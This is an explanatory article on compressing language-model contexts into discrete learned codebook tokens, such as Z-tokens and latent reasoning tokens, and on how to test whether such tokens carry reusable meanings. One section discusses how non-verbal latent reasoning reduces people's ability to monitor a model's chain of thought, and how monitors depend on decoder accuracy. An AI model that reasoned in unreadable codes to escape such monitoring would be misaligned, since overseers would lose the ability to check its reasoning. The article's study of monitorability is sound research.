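# Do the discrete tokens of a compressed context have meanings? How to test learned symbols in language models

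## How a language model's context is compressed into discrete tokens

Context compression shortens the material that a language model has to process before it can answer. Many methods delete words, write summaries or store vectors of numbers. A smaller group translates the material into a new vocabulary of between 64 and 10,000 symbols, so that a paragraph becomes a short string of code numbers. Each symbol is called a latent token, and the vocabulary, in which every entry has its own learned vector, is called the codebook. No person has assigned the symbols a meaning; the model learns to use them in training. It is not obvious that they are interpretable, though several of the researchers who build such systems call them that. A symbol could work like a word, with a sense that carries over from one text to the next, or like a few bytes from the middle of a zip file, which decode correctly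 only together with their neighbours.

### Tokens, embeddings, hidden states and contexts

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *zip2zip* (Geng, Ranchin and colleagues, 2025) compared tokenizers with between 128,000 and 256,000 entries. Each entry has an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The model's layers turn the embedding at each position into a hidden state, a vector that also depends on the other tokens the model can use at that position. For example, the word "bank" has a different hidden state after "river" than after "savings", though its embedding is the same. From the last hidden state, the model computes a score for each vocabulary entry, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to choose the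 next token.

The context is everything the model can draw on at a given moment: instructions, documents, earlier conversation, and the text the model has just produced. That text includes the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

Long contexts require a lot of computation and memory. Attention, the operation that lets one position draw on others, compares tokens in pairs, so the computation grows with the square of the context's length. The model also stores two vectors per layer for every past token to avoid computing them again. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) reports that with a hundred thousand tokens of context, these vectors take up more of the accelerator's memory than the model's weights. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) adds that quality also suffers, because long inputs mix the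 decisive evidence with repetition, outdated material and noise, and models do not use all positions equally well.

Colaco and Lahjouji write the task of every compressor as one optimisation problem. Let $H$ be the history, $C$ the compressor, $Z=C(H)$ the short version, $Q$ the question, $Y$ the right answer and $\mathcal{U}$ the model that works from $Z$. Then the designer solves

$$\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\mathcal{U}(C(H),Q),\,Y\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{rate}(Z)\le B .$$

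The first part is the expected error, and the second caps the size of $Z$ at a budget $B$. Neither part depends on whether people can read $Z$. If a compressed context turns out to be readable, that is either a by-product or the result of something the designer added.

### Soft tokens and discrete tokens

The older learned compressors produce soft tokens, which are continuous vectors that the model receives in place of text. These vectors are not drawn from a finite list. Gou describes gist tokens as a few learned positions where a model stores the content of a prompt so that it can attend to them during later generation. The in-context autoencoder compresses an input into a fixed number of memory slots, from which a model can recover the text. Colaco and Lahjouji call the whole class "opaque", and Gou notes that it is hard to tell which facts such a compressed state preserves, or where information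 was lost when an answer is wrong.

A discrete latent token is a choice from a list of codes. A choice among 10,000 codes carries at most $\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13.3$ bits, while a vector of 896 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 14,336 bits. Codes also repeat, which matters more for interpretation. Two soft tokens are practically never identical, but one can collect every text in which code 42 occurs and compare them to investigate what the code might mean.

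### Two ways to learn a codebook

Training adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the error. Picking one code from a list breaks this computation, because a small change in the input usually has no effect on the choice and occasionally switches it to a different code. Designers have two common ways around this problem.

The first is nearest-neighbour vector quantisation, which Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, adopt from an image and audio model known as the VQ-VAE. An encoder network turns a stretch of text into a vector $h$. The system measures the distance from $h$ to every code vector $c_k$, takes the index of the closest one, and passes that code vector on in place of $h$:

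$$a=\arg\min_k \lVert h-c_k\rVert^2,\qquad \hat h=c_a .$$

Take a toy codebook with $c_1=(1,0)$, $c_2=(0,1)$ and $c_3=(-1,0)$, and let $h=(0.9,\,0.2)$. The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the system emits code 1 and the decoder receives $(1,0)$. For the gradient, the designer uses the stop-gradient operator $\text{sg}[\cdot]$, which leaves a value as it is but lets no gradient through. The decoder's input becomes $h+\text{sg}[\hat h-h]$. Numerically this equals $\hat h$. In the gradient computation the bracket counts as a constant, so the signal reaches the encoder as though no rounding had taken place. This is the straight-through trick. The full loss has three terms:

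$$-\log p(\text{text}\mid \hat h)\;+\;\lVert \text{sg}[h]-c_a\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\,\lVert h-\text{sg}[c_a]\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pulls the chosen code vector towards the encoder's output (its value is 0.05 in the example), and the third pulls the encoder's output towards the code vector (its value is 0.005 if $\beta=0.1$).

The second way, Gumbel-Softmax, does without distances. The compressor gives each code $j$ a score $\ell_j$, just as it would score ordinary next words. In the standard form of the method, the system draws a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 for each code, converts it into noise $g_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$, and computes

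$$y_j=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\ell_k+g_k)/\tau\big)} .$$

Suppose three codes have scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the noise comes out as −0.3, 1.1 and 0.2. The sums are 1.7, 2.1 and 0.3, and at temperature $\tau=1$ the weights are 0.37, 0.54 and 0.09. Code 2 wins this draw, although code 1 had the higher score; over many draws it wins 24 per cent of the time, which is its ordinary softmax probability. A lower temperature pushes the largest weight towards 1. The weighted average of all code embeddings is $e_{\text{soft}}$, the embedding of the winner is $e_{\text{hard}}$, and the decoder receives

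$$e=e_{\text{hard}}+\big[e_{\text{soft}}-\text{sg}(e_{\text{soft}})\big].$$

The value is that of the winner, while the gradient flows through the average and so reaches the scores of all the codes.

The choice of method has some effect on what a code means. Under nearest-neighbour assignment, each code covers a region of the encoder's space, so two stretches of text that the encoder places close together receive the same code. Gumbel-Softmax selects codes by score instead of distance, so any similarity between the uses of a code has to come from the rest of the training. Neither method requires a region or a score to match a human concept.

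Both methods can fail through codebook collapse, in which a handful of codes takes over and the rest fall out of use. Codes that win early receive all the training and therefore win more often. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, add a penalty on uneven use. If $\hat q_j$ is the average weight of code $j$ over a batch of examples and $u_j$ its share under perfectly even use, the penalty is, apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite,

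$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\sum_j \hat q_j\,(\log \hat q_j-\log u_j).$$

The penalty is zero when all codes are used equally often. It would be $\ln 8\approx 2.1$ for a compressor that spread its choices evenly over 1,000 of 8,000 codes, and $\ln 8{,}000\approx 9.0$ for one that always picked the same code. But the average is taken over soft weights, so a compressor that weights all codes about equally at every position also gets a low penalty, even if its final choices are uneven. Because the penalty pushes towards even usage, wide use of the codebook is no evidence that the codes mean anything.

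*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses nearest-neighbour assignment, guards against collapse differently. It initialises the codebook from clusters in real reasoning data and adds Gaussian noise to $h$ before searching for the closest code, so that the search sometimes selects neighbouring codes. During the first pass through the data, the decoder also receives the unrounded vectors, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0.

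### Z-tokens: a language model as its own translator

Li and colleagues' system compresses ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles, news stories and scientific papers, into what they call Z-tokens. It uses a single pretrained model, the small Qwen3-0.6B in most experiments. The model's main weights stay frozen, and interchangeable sets of weights called LoRA adapters are added to them. One adapter makes the model a compressor and another makes it a decompressor.

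The compressor has the model's original vocabulary plus about 8,000 new entries, and when compressing it may emit only the new ones. It produces them one after another, as it would produce words:

$$p(Z\mid X)=\prod_{t=1}^{K}p(z_t\mid X,\,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

Each code therefore depends on the whole input $X$ and on the codes before it. No rule assigns the fifth Z-token, for example, to a particular phrase.

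The new vocabulary includes an end marker, and compression stops when the compressor emits it, so the length $K$ can vary from text to text. To keep $K$ near a target, training adds a penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}=(K/N-1/r)^2$, where $N$ is the length of the input and $r$ is the intended compression ratio. For 1,024 text tokens and $r=4$, the penalty is zero at 256 Z-tokens, 0.003 at 200, 0.062 at one, and 0.56 at 1,024, which is no compression. The penalty controls the length only loosely. On Wikipedia text, the average compression ratio was 5.1 with $r=4$ and 9.4 with $r=8$.

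Li and colleagues also work out how a fixed budget of codes ought to spread over a text. Suppose that segment $i$ has information density $H_i$ (how hard it is to predict from what precedes it) and that the error remaining after $K_i$ codes is $H_i e^{-bK_i}$, where $b$ measures how much each further code helps. Minimising the total error under the budget gives

$$K_i^\star=\tfrac{1}{b}\big(\log(bH_i)-\log\lambda\big),$$

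with $\lambda$ set by the budget. Denser segments receive more codes, but only logarithmically: a doubling of the density adds $(\ln 2)/b$ codes. They do not claim that the trained network solves this problem exactly. In a diagnostic test on 10,000 segments of 256 text tokens each, the direction was right. The most predictable fifth of the segments received 37.1 Z-tokens on average and the least predictable fifth 59.8. A Z-token thus covers roughly seven text tokens in easy passages and a little over four in hard ones, which complicates any attempt to state what a single code "stands for".

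The decompressor converts Z-tokens into text and can emit only ordinary words. At each step it conditions on the full sequence of Z-tokens and the text it has already written. Li and colleagues train it both to restore the original text and to produce a summary or an answer directly from the Z-tokens. They also train a third adapter that converts a prompt's Z-tokens into a response's Z-tokens, which the decompressor then translates.

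In training, the usual practice is teacher forcing, where the model predicts each word after the true preceding words. In use, the model has only its own earlier words to go on, which is free decoding, and its mistakes pile up. Li and colleagues therefore replace the true previous word with the model's own prediction at a rate that rises from 0 to one half in the course of training. The complete objective is

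$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{tr}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{com}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tr}}$ is the negative log-probability of the target text and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{com}}$ keeps the soft and hard embeddings of a code close to each other. (The $\lambda$ here is a weight and has nothing to do with the budget.) For inputs longer than the window of 1,024 tokens, the system compresses overlapping windows separately, and a further term asks that the codes for the shared stretch agree.

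None of these terms rewards using a code the same way in different texts. The decompressor receives all the codes together, so any way of dividing information among them works equally well if it lets the decompressor produce the right words. Consistent use could still emerge, because the same 8,000 codes must be reused across all texts. Li and colleagues report that it does, but they do not claim that each Z-token has an invariant standalone meaning.

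Experiments determined the size of the codebook. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) rose from 16.2 with 1,000 codes to 28.0 with 4,000 and 33.4 with 8,000, and was 33.3 with 10,000. Compression reduced the time the 4-billion-parameter model took on a 30,000-token input from 22.7 to 17.2 seconds, and peak memory during generation from 56.5 to 25.4 gigabytes. The time saving is modest compared with what the square law implies, because the compressor still has to process the full text once.

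### Latent tokens for reasoning

Three other systems compress a model's chain of thought and leave the user's documents alone.

Token Assorted is the earliest of these designs and the easiest to picture. Su and colleagues cut text into chunks of 16 tokens and train a vector-quantising autoencoder to represent each chunk by one of 1,024 codes, so 16 tokens are compressed into ten bits. They then rewrite a language model's training examples, replacing the first $m$ tokens of the reasoning with $m/16$ codes and leaving the rest as text. They draw $m$ at random for each example, up to a maximum of 256. The model learns to continue from codes into text by ordinary next-token prediction. Reasoning traces became 17 per cent shorter on average. Of all the designs here, this one has the clearest link between a code and a stretch of words. However, the autoencoder's decoder also receives an embedding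 of the prompt, so a code can omit information the prompt already provides, and the same code may decode differently under another question.

To build their system, Discrete Latent Reasoning, Chang and colleagues render about a million written chains of thought as images and pass them to the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model for reading text in images. The encoder condenses each image into at most 256 feature vectors, and the system assigns each vector to one of 10,000 codes. A text decoder learns to recover the original words from the codes. The feature vectors come from positions that can attend to the entire image, so here too a code doesn't correspond to a fixed span of text.

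The language model then learns to use the codes in three stages. First, training updates only the layers that connect the codebook to the model. Next, the model learns to produce the codes for a problem and then the answer. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. On four sets of arithmetic problems, the finished 4-billion-parameter vision-language model used 5.4 latent tokens on average, compared with 108 text tokens for a version trained on written reasoning, but the latent-token model answered fewer problems correctly (63 against 79 per cent).

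The auxiliary decoder is the part of the design that matters most for interpretation. During the second stage, it receives the embeddings of the latent tokens and learns to write out the reasoning. A stop-gradient separates it from the language model, so the decoder adapts to the codes without changing them. In the third stage, the decoder translates the model's latent tokens into text, and a frozen second model tries to solve the problem from that text. The second model's success adds to the reward with a weight of 0.25, so the language model is trained partly to produce codes that decode into useful text.

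Abstract Chain-of-Thought has no such decoder. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, add 64 reserved tokens with random embeddings to a language model and let it emit at most 128 of them before it answers. Each training sequence contains the question, a written chain of thought, a run of reserved tokens and the answer. An attention mask lets the reserved tokens attend to the written reasoning but hides it from the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer only through the positions of the reserved tokens. The model then trains without written reasoning, on sequences it has generated from the question alone. Ramji and colleagues run this cycle three times and finish with reinforcement learning, in which another language model grades the outputs. On a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way reached 90.8 per cent accuracy with 144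 generated tokens per problem, compared with 92.6 per cent with 1,671 tokens for a model that reasoned in words.

In the first cycle, the reserved tokens are drawn at random, so a token's identity (which codebook entry is at a position) carries no information about the reasoning. The hidden states at those positions carry all of that information, and they depend on everything the positions can attend to. In later cycles the model chooses the tokens, so their identities can also carry information, but they don't have to. A printout of the latent tokens shows only their identities, not their hidden states.

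### A compressed vocabulary with a known expansion

Unlike these systems, zip2zip uses compressed tokens whose expansions are always known. It applies Lempel-Ziv-Welch compression, a method from file compression, to the token stream while the model is running. The algorithm records sequences of tokens and replaces later occurrences with a single new token, called a hypertoken. If "to be" has already appeared, its next appearance can take one position instead of two. In their experiments, Geng and colleagues limit each hypertoken to at most three ordinary tokens. A small network computes a hypertoken's embedding from the embeddings of its parts, and a table lists what each hypertoken stands for, so software can restore the exact text. zip2zip shortened sequences by 20 to 60 per cent, much less than the learned codebooks do.

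The table starts empty in every session, so the same hypertoken number can stand for "torch" in one conversation and for part of a French name in the next. A hypertoken can therefore be fully readable, because its expansion is known, and still have no stable meaning.

| System | What one token stands for | Codebook size | Training signal | Who or what reads the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-tokens | A variable share of a text, about five text tokens at the fourfold setting | About 8,000 | Restoring or continuing the text, or answering; penalties on length, uneven use and soft–hard mismatch | The decompressor; optionally a model that works on Z-tokens |
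| Token Assorted | A chunk of 16 tokens of reasoning, given the prompt | 1,024 | Restoring the chunk; then next-token prediction | The reasoning model; the autoencoder's decoder |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | One feature of an image of the written reasoning | 10,000 | Restoring the text; next-token prediction; rewards for answer, decoded reasoning and format | The reasoning model; an auxiliary text decoder |
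| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | No fixed stretch of text | 64 | Answering with the written reasoning hidden; self-generated examples; graded outputs | The reasoning model only |
| zip2zip | An exact sequence of two or three ordinary tokens | Empty at the start, grows during use | Next-token prediction on compressed text; restoring the parts | The model; anyone with the lookup table |

### Why it matters whether people can read the tokens

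When a model reasons in words, a person or a second program can check those words for errors or signs of bad intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety" in the title of a 2025 position paper. Ramji and colleagues recommend their latent-token method for settings where people don't need to read the reasoning, but suggest that the reserved tokens could offer a new interface for monitoring and auditing. They also cite earlier findings that reasoning in plain words can be unfaithful to what the model computes. Chang and colleagues present readability as an advantage of discrete codes over continuous vectors, but concede that with a poorly trained decoder, the decoded text would get worse while the codes kept working for the model. A monitor who relied on that text would therefore depend on the decoder's accuracy. Similarly, if an assistant stores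 a contract or a medical history as latent tokens and later gives a wrong answer, someone has to find out whether the fact was missing from the store or the model failed to use it. A list of code numbers helps only if the codes have meanings that a person can look up and check.

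## What it means for a token to have a reusable meaning

Suppose a dictionary of latent tokens defines code 42 as "a deadline". This entry could amount to as many as five claims, and the word "interpretable" covers all of them. The simplest claim is about production, meaning that the compressor emits code 42 when a text mentions a deadline and seldom otherwise. The second is about effect, meaning that the decompressor writes about a deadline when code 42 is in the sequence. The third is that production and effect agree, which can fail if the compressor emits the code for deadlines but the decompressor responds to it only by writing in a legal style. The fourth is stability, meaning that production and effect stay the same in contracts, news stories and recipes. The fifth is that the code combines regularly with other codes. For example, code 42 next to a code for Friday might yield a Friday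 deadline, and replacing the Friday code with a Monday code would then change only the day.

Production, effect and agreement can hold for a whole sequence without holding for any token in it. Suppose a compressor turns a paragraph into codes 42, 7 and 310, and the decompressor restores the paragraph. The paragraph is then both the cause and the effect of the sequence, but code 42 may still have no meaning of its own. In practice, stability applies only to single tokens or very short groups, because longer sequences hardly ever recur. Five codes from a codebook of 8,000 can form about $3\times10^{19}$ sequences. Regular combination is a property of sequences, but it requires each token to make a consistent contribution.

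The signalling game in the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* is a minimal version of this arrangement. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players want the receiver to choose it. With two states and two signals, two pairings always succeed: signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2, or the reverse. Lewis called these signalling systems. Nothing in the signals makes one system better than the other, so their meaning consists in the matching habits of sender and receiver. The game also has equilibria in which the sender sends the same signal in every state and the receiver ignores it, much as in codebook collapse.

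Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), measured a signal's content by how it changes the probabilities of different states. For each state, he divided its probability after the signal by its probability before, then took the logarithm. A signal that raises the probability of rain from a quarter to a half has one bit of content in favour of rain. The measure needs no human interpreter, so it suits codes that no person designed. However, the signal in the basic signalling game is a single unit. For a compressor, that unit is the whole token sequence, so the game doesn't determine what the individual tokens mean.

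### The re-encoding argument

Accurate reconstruction does not imply that individual tokens have meanings.

Let $E$ be the compressor and $D$ the decompressor, and suppose that $D(E(x))=x$ for every text $x$. Now take any one-to-one map $\pi$ from the set of sequences onto itself, that is, a rule that exchanges sequences for one another without ever merging two. Build a second system that applies $\pi$ after compressing and reverses it before decompressing:

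$$E'=\pi\circ E,\qquad D'=D\circ\pi^{-1},\qquad D'(E'(x))=D\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(E(x)))\big)=x .$$

The second system reconstructs every text exactly as the first does, including any mistakes. The remaining premise is that for some choices of $\pi$, tokens with a steady meaning in the first system have none in the second. If that is true, two systems can have identical reconstruction scores even though only one has meaningful tokens, and a researcher cannot tell from the score alone which one they have.

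A map $\pi$ damages the tokens' reusable meanings when it makes a new token depend on several old ones. If $\pi$ only swaps codes 42 and 97 wherever they occur, we can correct the dictionary by swapping their entries.

An example with nine messages is enough to prove the remaining premise. Each message is a colour and a shape. Let $c$ be 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for blue, and let $h$ be 0 for a circle, 1 for a square and 2 for a triangle. Code A sends the pair $(c,\,h)$. Code B sends the pair $(c+h,\;c+2h)$, with each sum replaced by its remainder after division by 3.

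| Message | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| red square | 0 1 | 1 2 |
| red triangle | 0 2 | 2 1 |
| green circle | 1 0 | 1 1 |
| green square | 1 1 | 2 0 |
| green triangle | 1 2 | 0 2 |
| blue circle | 2 0 | 2 2 |
| blue square | 2 1 | 0 1 |
| blue triangle | 2 2 | 1 0 |

All nine pairs in code B are different, so a decompressor can recover the message exactly. If the symbols are $b_1$ and $b_2$, then $c=2(b_1+b_2)$ and $h=b_2-b_1$, again taking remainders. The pair 0 2 gives $c=1$, since 4 leaves remainder 1, and $h=2$, which together mean a green triangle.

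If the nine messages are equally likely, the uncertainty about the colour is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. Code A's first symbol removes all of it. In code B, a first symbol of 0 leaves three candidates, the red circle, the green triangle and the blue square, so each colour still has a probability of one third. The mutual information between the symbol and the colour is the uncertainty before seeing the symbol minus the uncertainty after, which is $1.58-1.58=0$. The result is the same for the other values, for the second symbol, and for shape. Each symbol's content about colour is also zero on Skyrms's measure, since $\log(\tfrac13/\tfrac13)=0$.

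There are $9!=362{,}880$ ways to assign the nine pairs of symbols to the nine messages, and all of them allow perfect reconstruction. In 72 of them, one position gives the colour and the other the shape, as in code A. In another 72, neither symbol by itself carries any information about colour or shape, as in code B. The other penalties that Li and colleagues use in training would not distinguish A from B either, because both codes have the same length and use every symbol equally often.

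### What limits the argument

Scrambled codes are possible, but most would exceed the model's capacity. Specifying an arbitrary one-to-one map on sequences of just three codes from a codebook of 8,000 takes about 19 trillion bits. The small model behind the Z-tokens has 600 million weights, which hold about 10 billion bits at 16 bits each. Limited capacity does not rule out simple scramblings such as code B, which needs only addition and remainders, operations a small network can learn.

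A second limit is the model's earlier training. The Z-token system builds on a model trained on human text, where a word contributes something similar to most of the sentences it appears in. It is plausibly easier for such a model to use new tokens in the same way, but this is a conjecture that still has to be tested by measuring how the model uses them.

Networks also learn some codes more easily than others. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, trained small recurrent networks to decode two fixed languages that encoded two attributes of 31 values each. One language had the form of code A. The other was entangled, and with three values per attribute instead of 31 it would be code B with its positions swapped. LSTM networks trained to output the two attributes needed on average 5.3 passes through the data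 to learn the first language perfectly and 20.1 to learn the entangled one. On combinations absent from training, their accuracy was 97 per cent with the first language and 8 per cent with the entangled one.

They then changed the task so that the network had to output the sum and difference of the attributes. The network now learned the entangled language faster, in 5.5 passes rather than 20.1, and reached 97 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 6 per cent for the other language. Training thus favours codes whose symbols correspond to the parts of the required output. Having to write the separate words "red" and "circle" puts some pressure on a decompressor towards code A, but this pressure depends on the task and would be weaker for a reader that only has to give a final answer. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues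 (2020) found that new learners pick up compositional languages more easily, though such languages do not generalise better.

Earlier work on images reached a similar result for continuous variables. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) asked whether a system trained only on unlabelled data can find the separate factors that generated the data, such as the position and colour of an object. Suppose there are two or more true factors $z$, which are independent and have a joint probability density. Their theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$. A generator that works from $f(z)$ can therefore produce the same data as one that works from $z$. A method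 given only the data cannot distinguish the two generators, so the representation it learns mixes the factors of at least one of them.

The theorem assumes a density, so it does not apply directly to a finite codebook. The nine messages are a discrete counterpart because code B's two symbols are independent and evenly distributed, just like colour and shape. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They concluded that any success depends on assumptions built into the model and matched by the data, and that researchers should state those assumptions. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that steers training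 towards the separated solution. The same is true for text compressors, so each system's tokens need to be tested separately.

### Could the sum be a meaning?

A defender of code B can correctly reply that its first symbol means something, namely the sum of the colour number and the shape number. The symbol carries 1.58 bits about that sum. Calling the sum an artificial compound of colour and shape doesn't refute this, because the same objection can be made to code A. If we call code B's two quantities $u$ and $v$, then colour is $2(u+v)$ and shape is $v-u$, so to someone who thought in terms of $u$ and $v$, colour would be the artificial compound and code A the scrambled code.

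Nelson Goodman raised this problem for predicates in general. *Goodman's Aesthetics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) defines an object as "grue" if it is observed by a certain time $t$ and found to be green, or if it is not observed by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for emeralds first examined after $t$. Goodman saw no difference in principle between the two predicates. People project "green" onto new cases because the word is entrenched through a long habit of successful use.

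Entrenchment is a better answer for latent tokens than it may seem, because a dictionary is meant for people to use. A person can check a text for the colour red, or even for "red circle, green triangle or blue square", but such lists become unmanageable with realistic numbers of attributes and values. A researcher who invents predicates after seeing the data can always find one that fits a token perfectly, if only by listing the token's occurrences. So researchers have to fix the properties that count as possible meanings before anyone looks at the tokens.

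### Assumptions that settle the factors

Research on identifiability offers an answer that relies less on habit. A hidden variable is identifiable if the observed data determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as renaming. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes recovering each variable separately from the weaker block recovery, in which a group of learned variables corresponds to a group of true ones. Code B allows only block recovery, because its two symbols as a pair determine colour and shape as a pair. For continuous variables, block recovery may be the most that is possible. *DSReg* (2026) considers systems that learn by matching related inputs, without reconstruction. Under Gaussian assumptions, these systems recover the true variables up to a rotation, so each learned variable may still be a mixture of true ones, and no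 further condition on the distribution can remove the mixing.

Discrete variables can be easier to identify, because rotating a set of separate values generally changes the set. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) restates a classical result by Allman and colleagues from 2009. Suppose data come from a finite number of hidden states, and at least three kinds of observation are independent once the state is known. If the states' distributions are also linearly independent in each kind of observation, the data determine the states up to renaming. For the toy world, this would yield nine states, but it would not show that they are combinations of three colours and three shapes.

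Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2021), in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles*, give conditions for that further step. One can always merge two hidden variables into one with more values, or split one into several, without changing the observed data. Their main remedy is to forbid twins, which are hidden variables that influence exactly the same observations. They also require that no variable's set of observations lies inside another's, that every combination of values occurs and produces a distinct distribution of observations, and that the variables be split as finely as these rules allow. Under these conditions, the data determine how many hidden variables there are and which variables influence which. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (2024) first finds the joint state, then uses their result to split it into components.

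Suppose the texts in the toy world contain one colour word and one shape word. Colour influences only the colour word, and shape only the shape word, so they are not twins. Code B's $u$ and $v$ each influence both words, so they are twins and the conditions exclude them. Colour is more natural than the sum here because the texts have a separate word for it, which breaks the symmetry behind the "grue" problem. If the language instead had nine unrelated words, one for each combination, colour and shape would be twins, and only the whole message would be recoverable.

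*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) likewise relies on sparse links between hidden variables and observations. The compressors do not guarantee sparse links, since a Z-token or a code in Discrete Latent Reasoning can influence any part of the restored text. Token Assorted comes closest because it uses fixed chunks, although a single chunk can contain several ideas.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a result for ordinary language models. They assume that discrete concepts generate the text, that the text nearly determines the concepts, and that the possible next tokens are varied enough, together with some regularity conditions. A model that predicts the next token perfectly then has final hidden states of the form

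$$f(x)\approx A\,[\log p(c_i\mid x)]_i+b ,$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $p(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability of the $i$-th combination of concepts given that text, and $A$ and $b$ are fixed. The matrix $A$ mixes the concepts, so a single number in the hidden state need not correspond to any one of them. More importantly for a dictionary, the result concerns hidden states and not token identities.

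### Information, use and misrepresentation

Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three testable conditions for when an internal state of a language model represents a property. She states them for a pattern of activations, meaning the vectors that a component produces across all the inputs of a task, but they also apply to latent tokens. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

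To test for information, she proposes a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the activations and has to succeed on new inputs. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the activations so that the property is harder for every plausible probe to recover, while leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the output gets worse. Such a change is hard to make exactly, because nobody knows how the rest of the model decodes the vector, and one vector can carry information about several properties.

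Her example of misrepresentation is a model that rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if some internal state represents parts of speech and can be wrong about them. Similarly, if code 42 means a deadline, a compressor that emits it for a text with no deadline has made a mistake, and the decompressor should then tend to add a deadline that wasn't in the original.

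Code B shows why information and use have to be tested together. Changing its first symbol from 0 to 1 while the second stays at 0 turns a red circle into a blue triangle. When the second symbol is 1, the same change turns a blue square into a green circle. The colour changes every time, so an experiment that recorded only whether the symbol affects the colour would show a strong effect, even though the symbol by itself carries no information about colour. In code A, the same change always turns red into green and never alters the shape. Harding writes that "individual messages are only informative relative to a decoding scheme", and in code B the scheme needs both symbols.

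The misrepresentation condition is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its test for representation because calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation does not by itself explain success or failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps all three conditions and applies them to a network that compares pairs of inputs. One variable carries information about whether two faces show the same expression, and the network needs that variable for its answer. When a circuit treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to call this a misrepresentation, which helps explain the wrong output. Even if a theory of representation can omit the condition, a dictionary needs it, because if no occurrence of code 42 could count as an error, no observation could show that its entry is false.

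### Words with several senses

Requiring each token to have one fixed meaning would be too strict a definition of reusable meaning. Goodman's conditions for what he called a notation show how strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every mark in a notation must belong to only one character, and it must be possible to determine which. Each character must refer to one class of things, no two classes may overlap, and it must be possible to determine which character any given thing falls under.

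A codebook meets Goodman's conditions on marks by construction, but soft tokens do not, because they are continuous. English words fail his conditions on reference, because "cape" can mean a piece of land or a piece of clothing, and some people are both "man" and "doctor". Code B is opaque, yet it meets every condition when they are applied to its complete sequences, each of which has exactly one message.

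A symbol's meaning can depend on context, as the meaning of "bank" does. Li and colleagues claim only this kind of meaning for Z-tokens, which they describe as "reusable, underspecified semantic codes rather than fixed lexical symbols". They show the same Z-tokens producing different text in different contexts. In their account, the neighbouring codes narrow the possibilities, the text written so far commits the decompressor to one of them, and restricting the output to ordinary vocabulary keeps it in natural language. But this description would also fit code B, whose first symbol stands for different things depending on its neighbour, so a criterion for reusable meaning has to distinguish an ambiguous word from an arbitrary fragment.

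An ambiguous word like "bank" differs from code B's first symbol in how its number of senses grows. "Bank" occurs beside thousands of different words but has a few senses. Code B's first symbol needs a new gloss (a short statement of its meaning) for every value of its neighbour. Let $m(n)$ be the smallest number of glosses that correctly describe at least 90 per cent of a token's occurrences across $n$ different neighbourhoods. In code A, one gloss, such as "red", is enough for the first symbol whether it has three possible neighbours or 31. In code B, the first symbol needs three glosses with three neighbours and 28 with 31.

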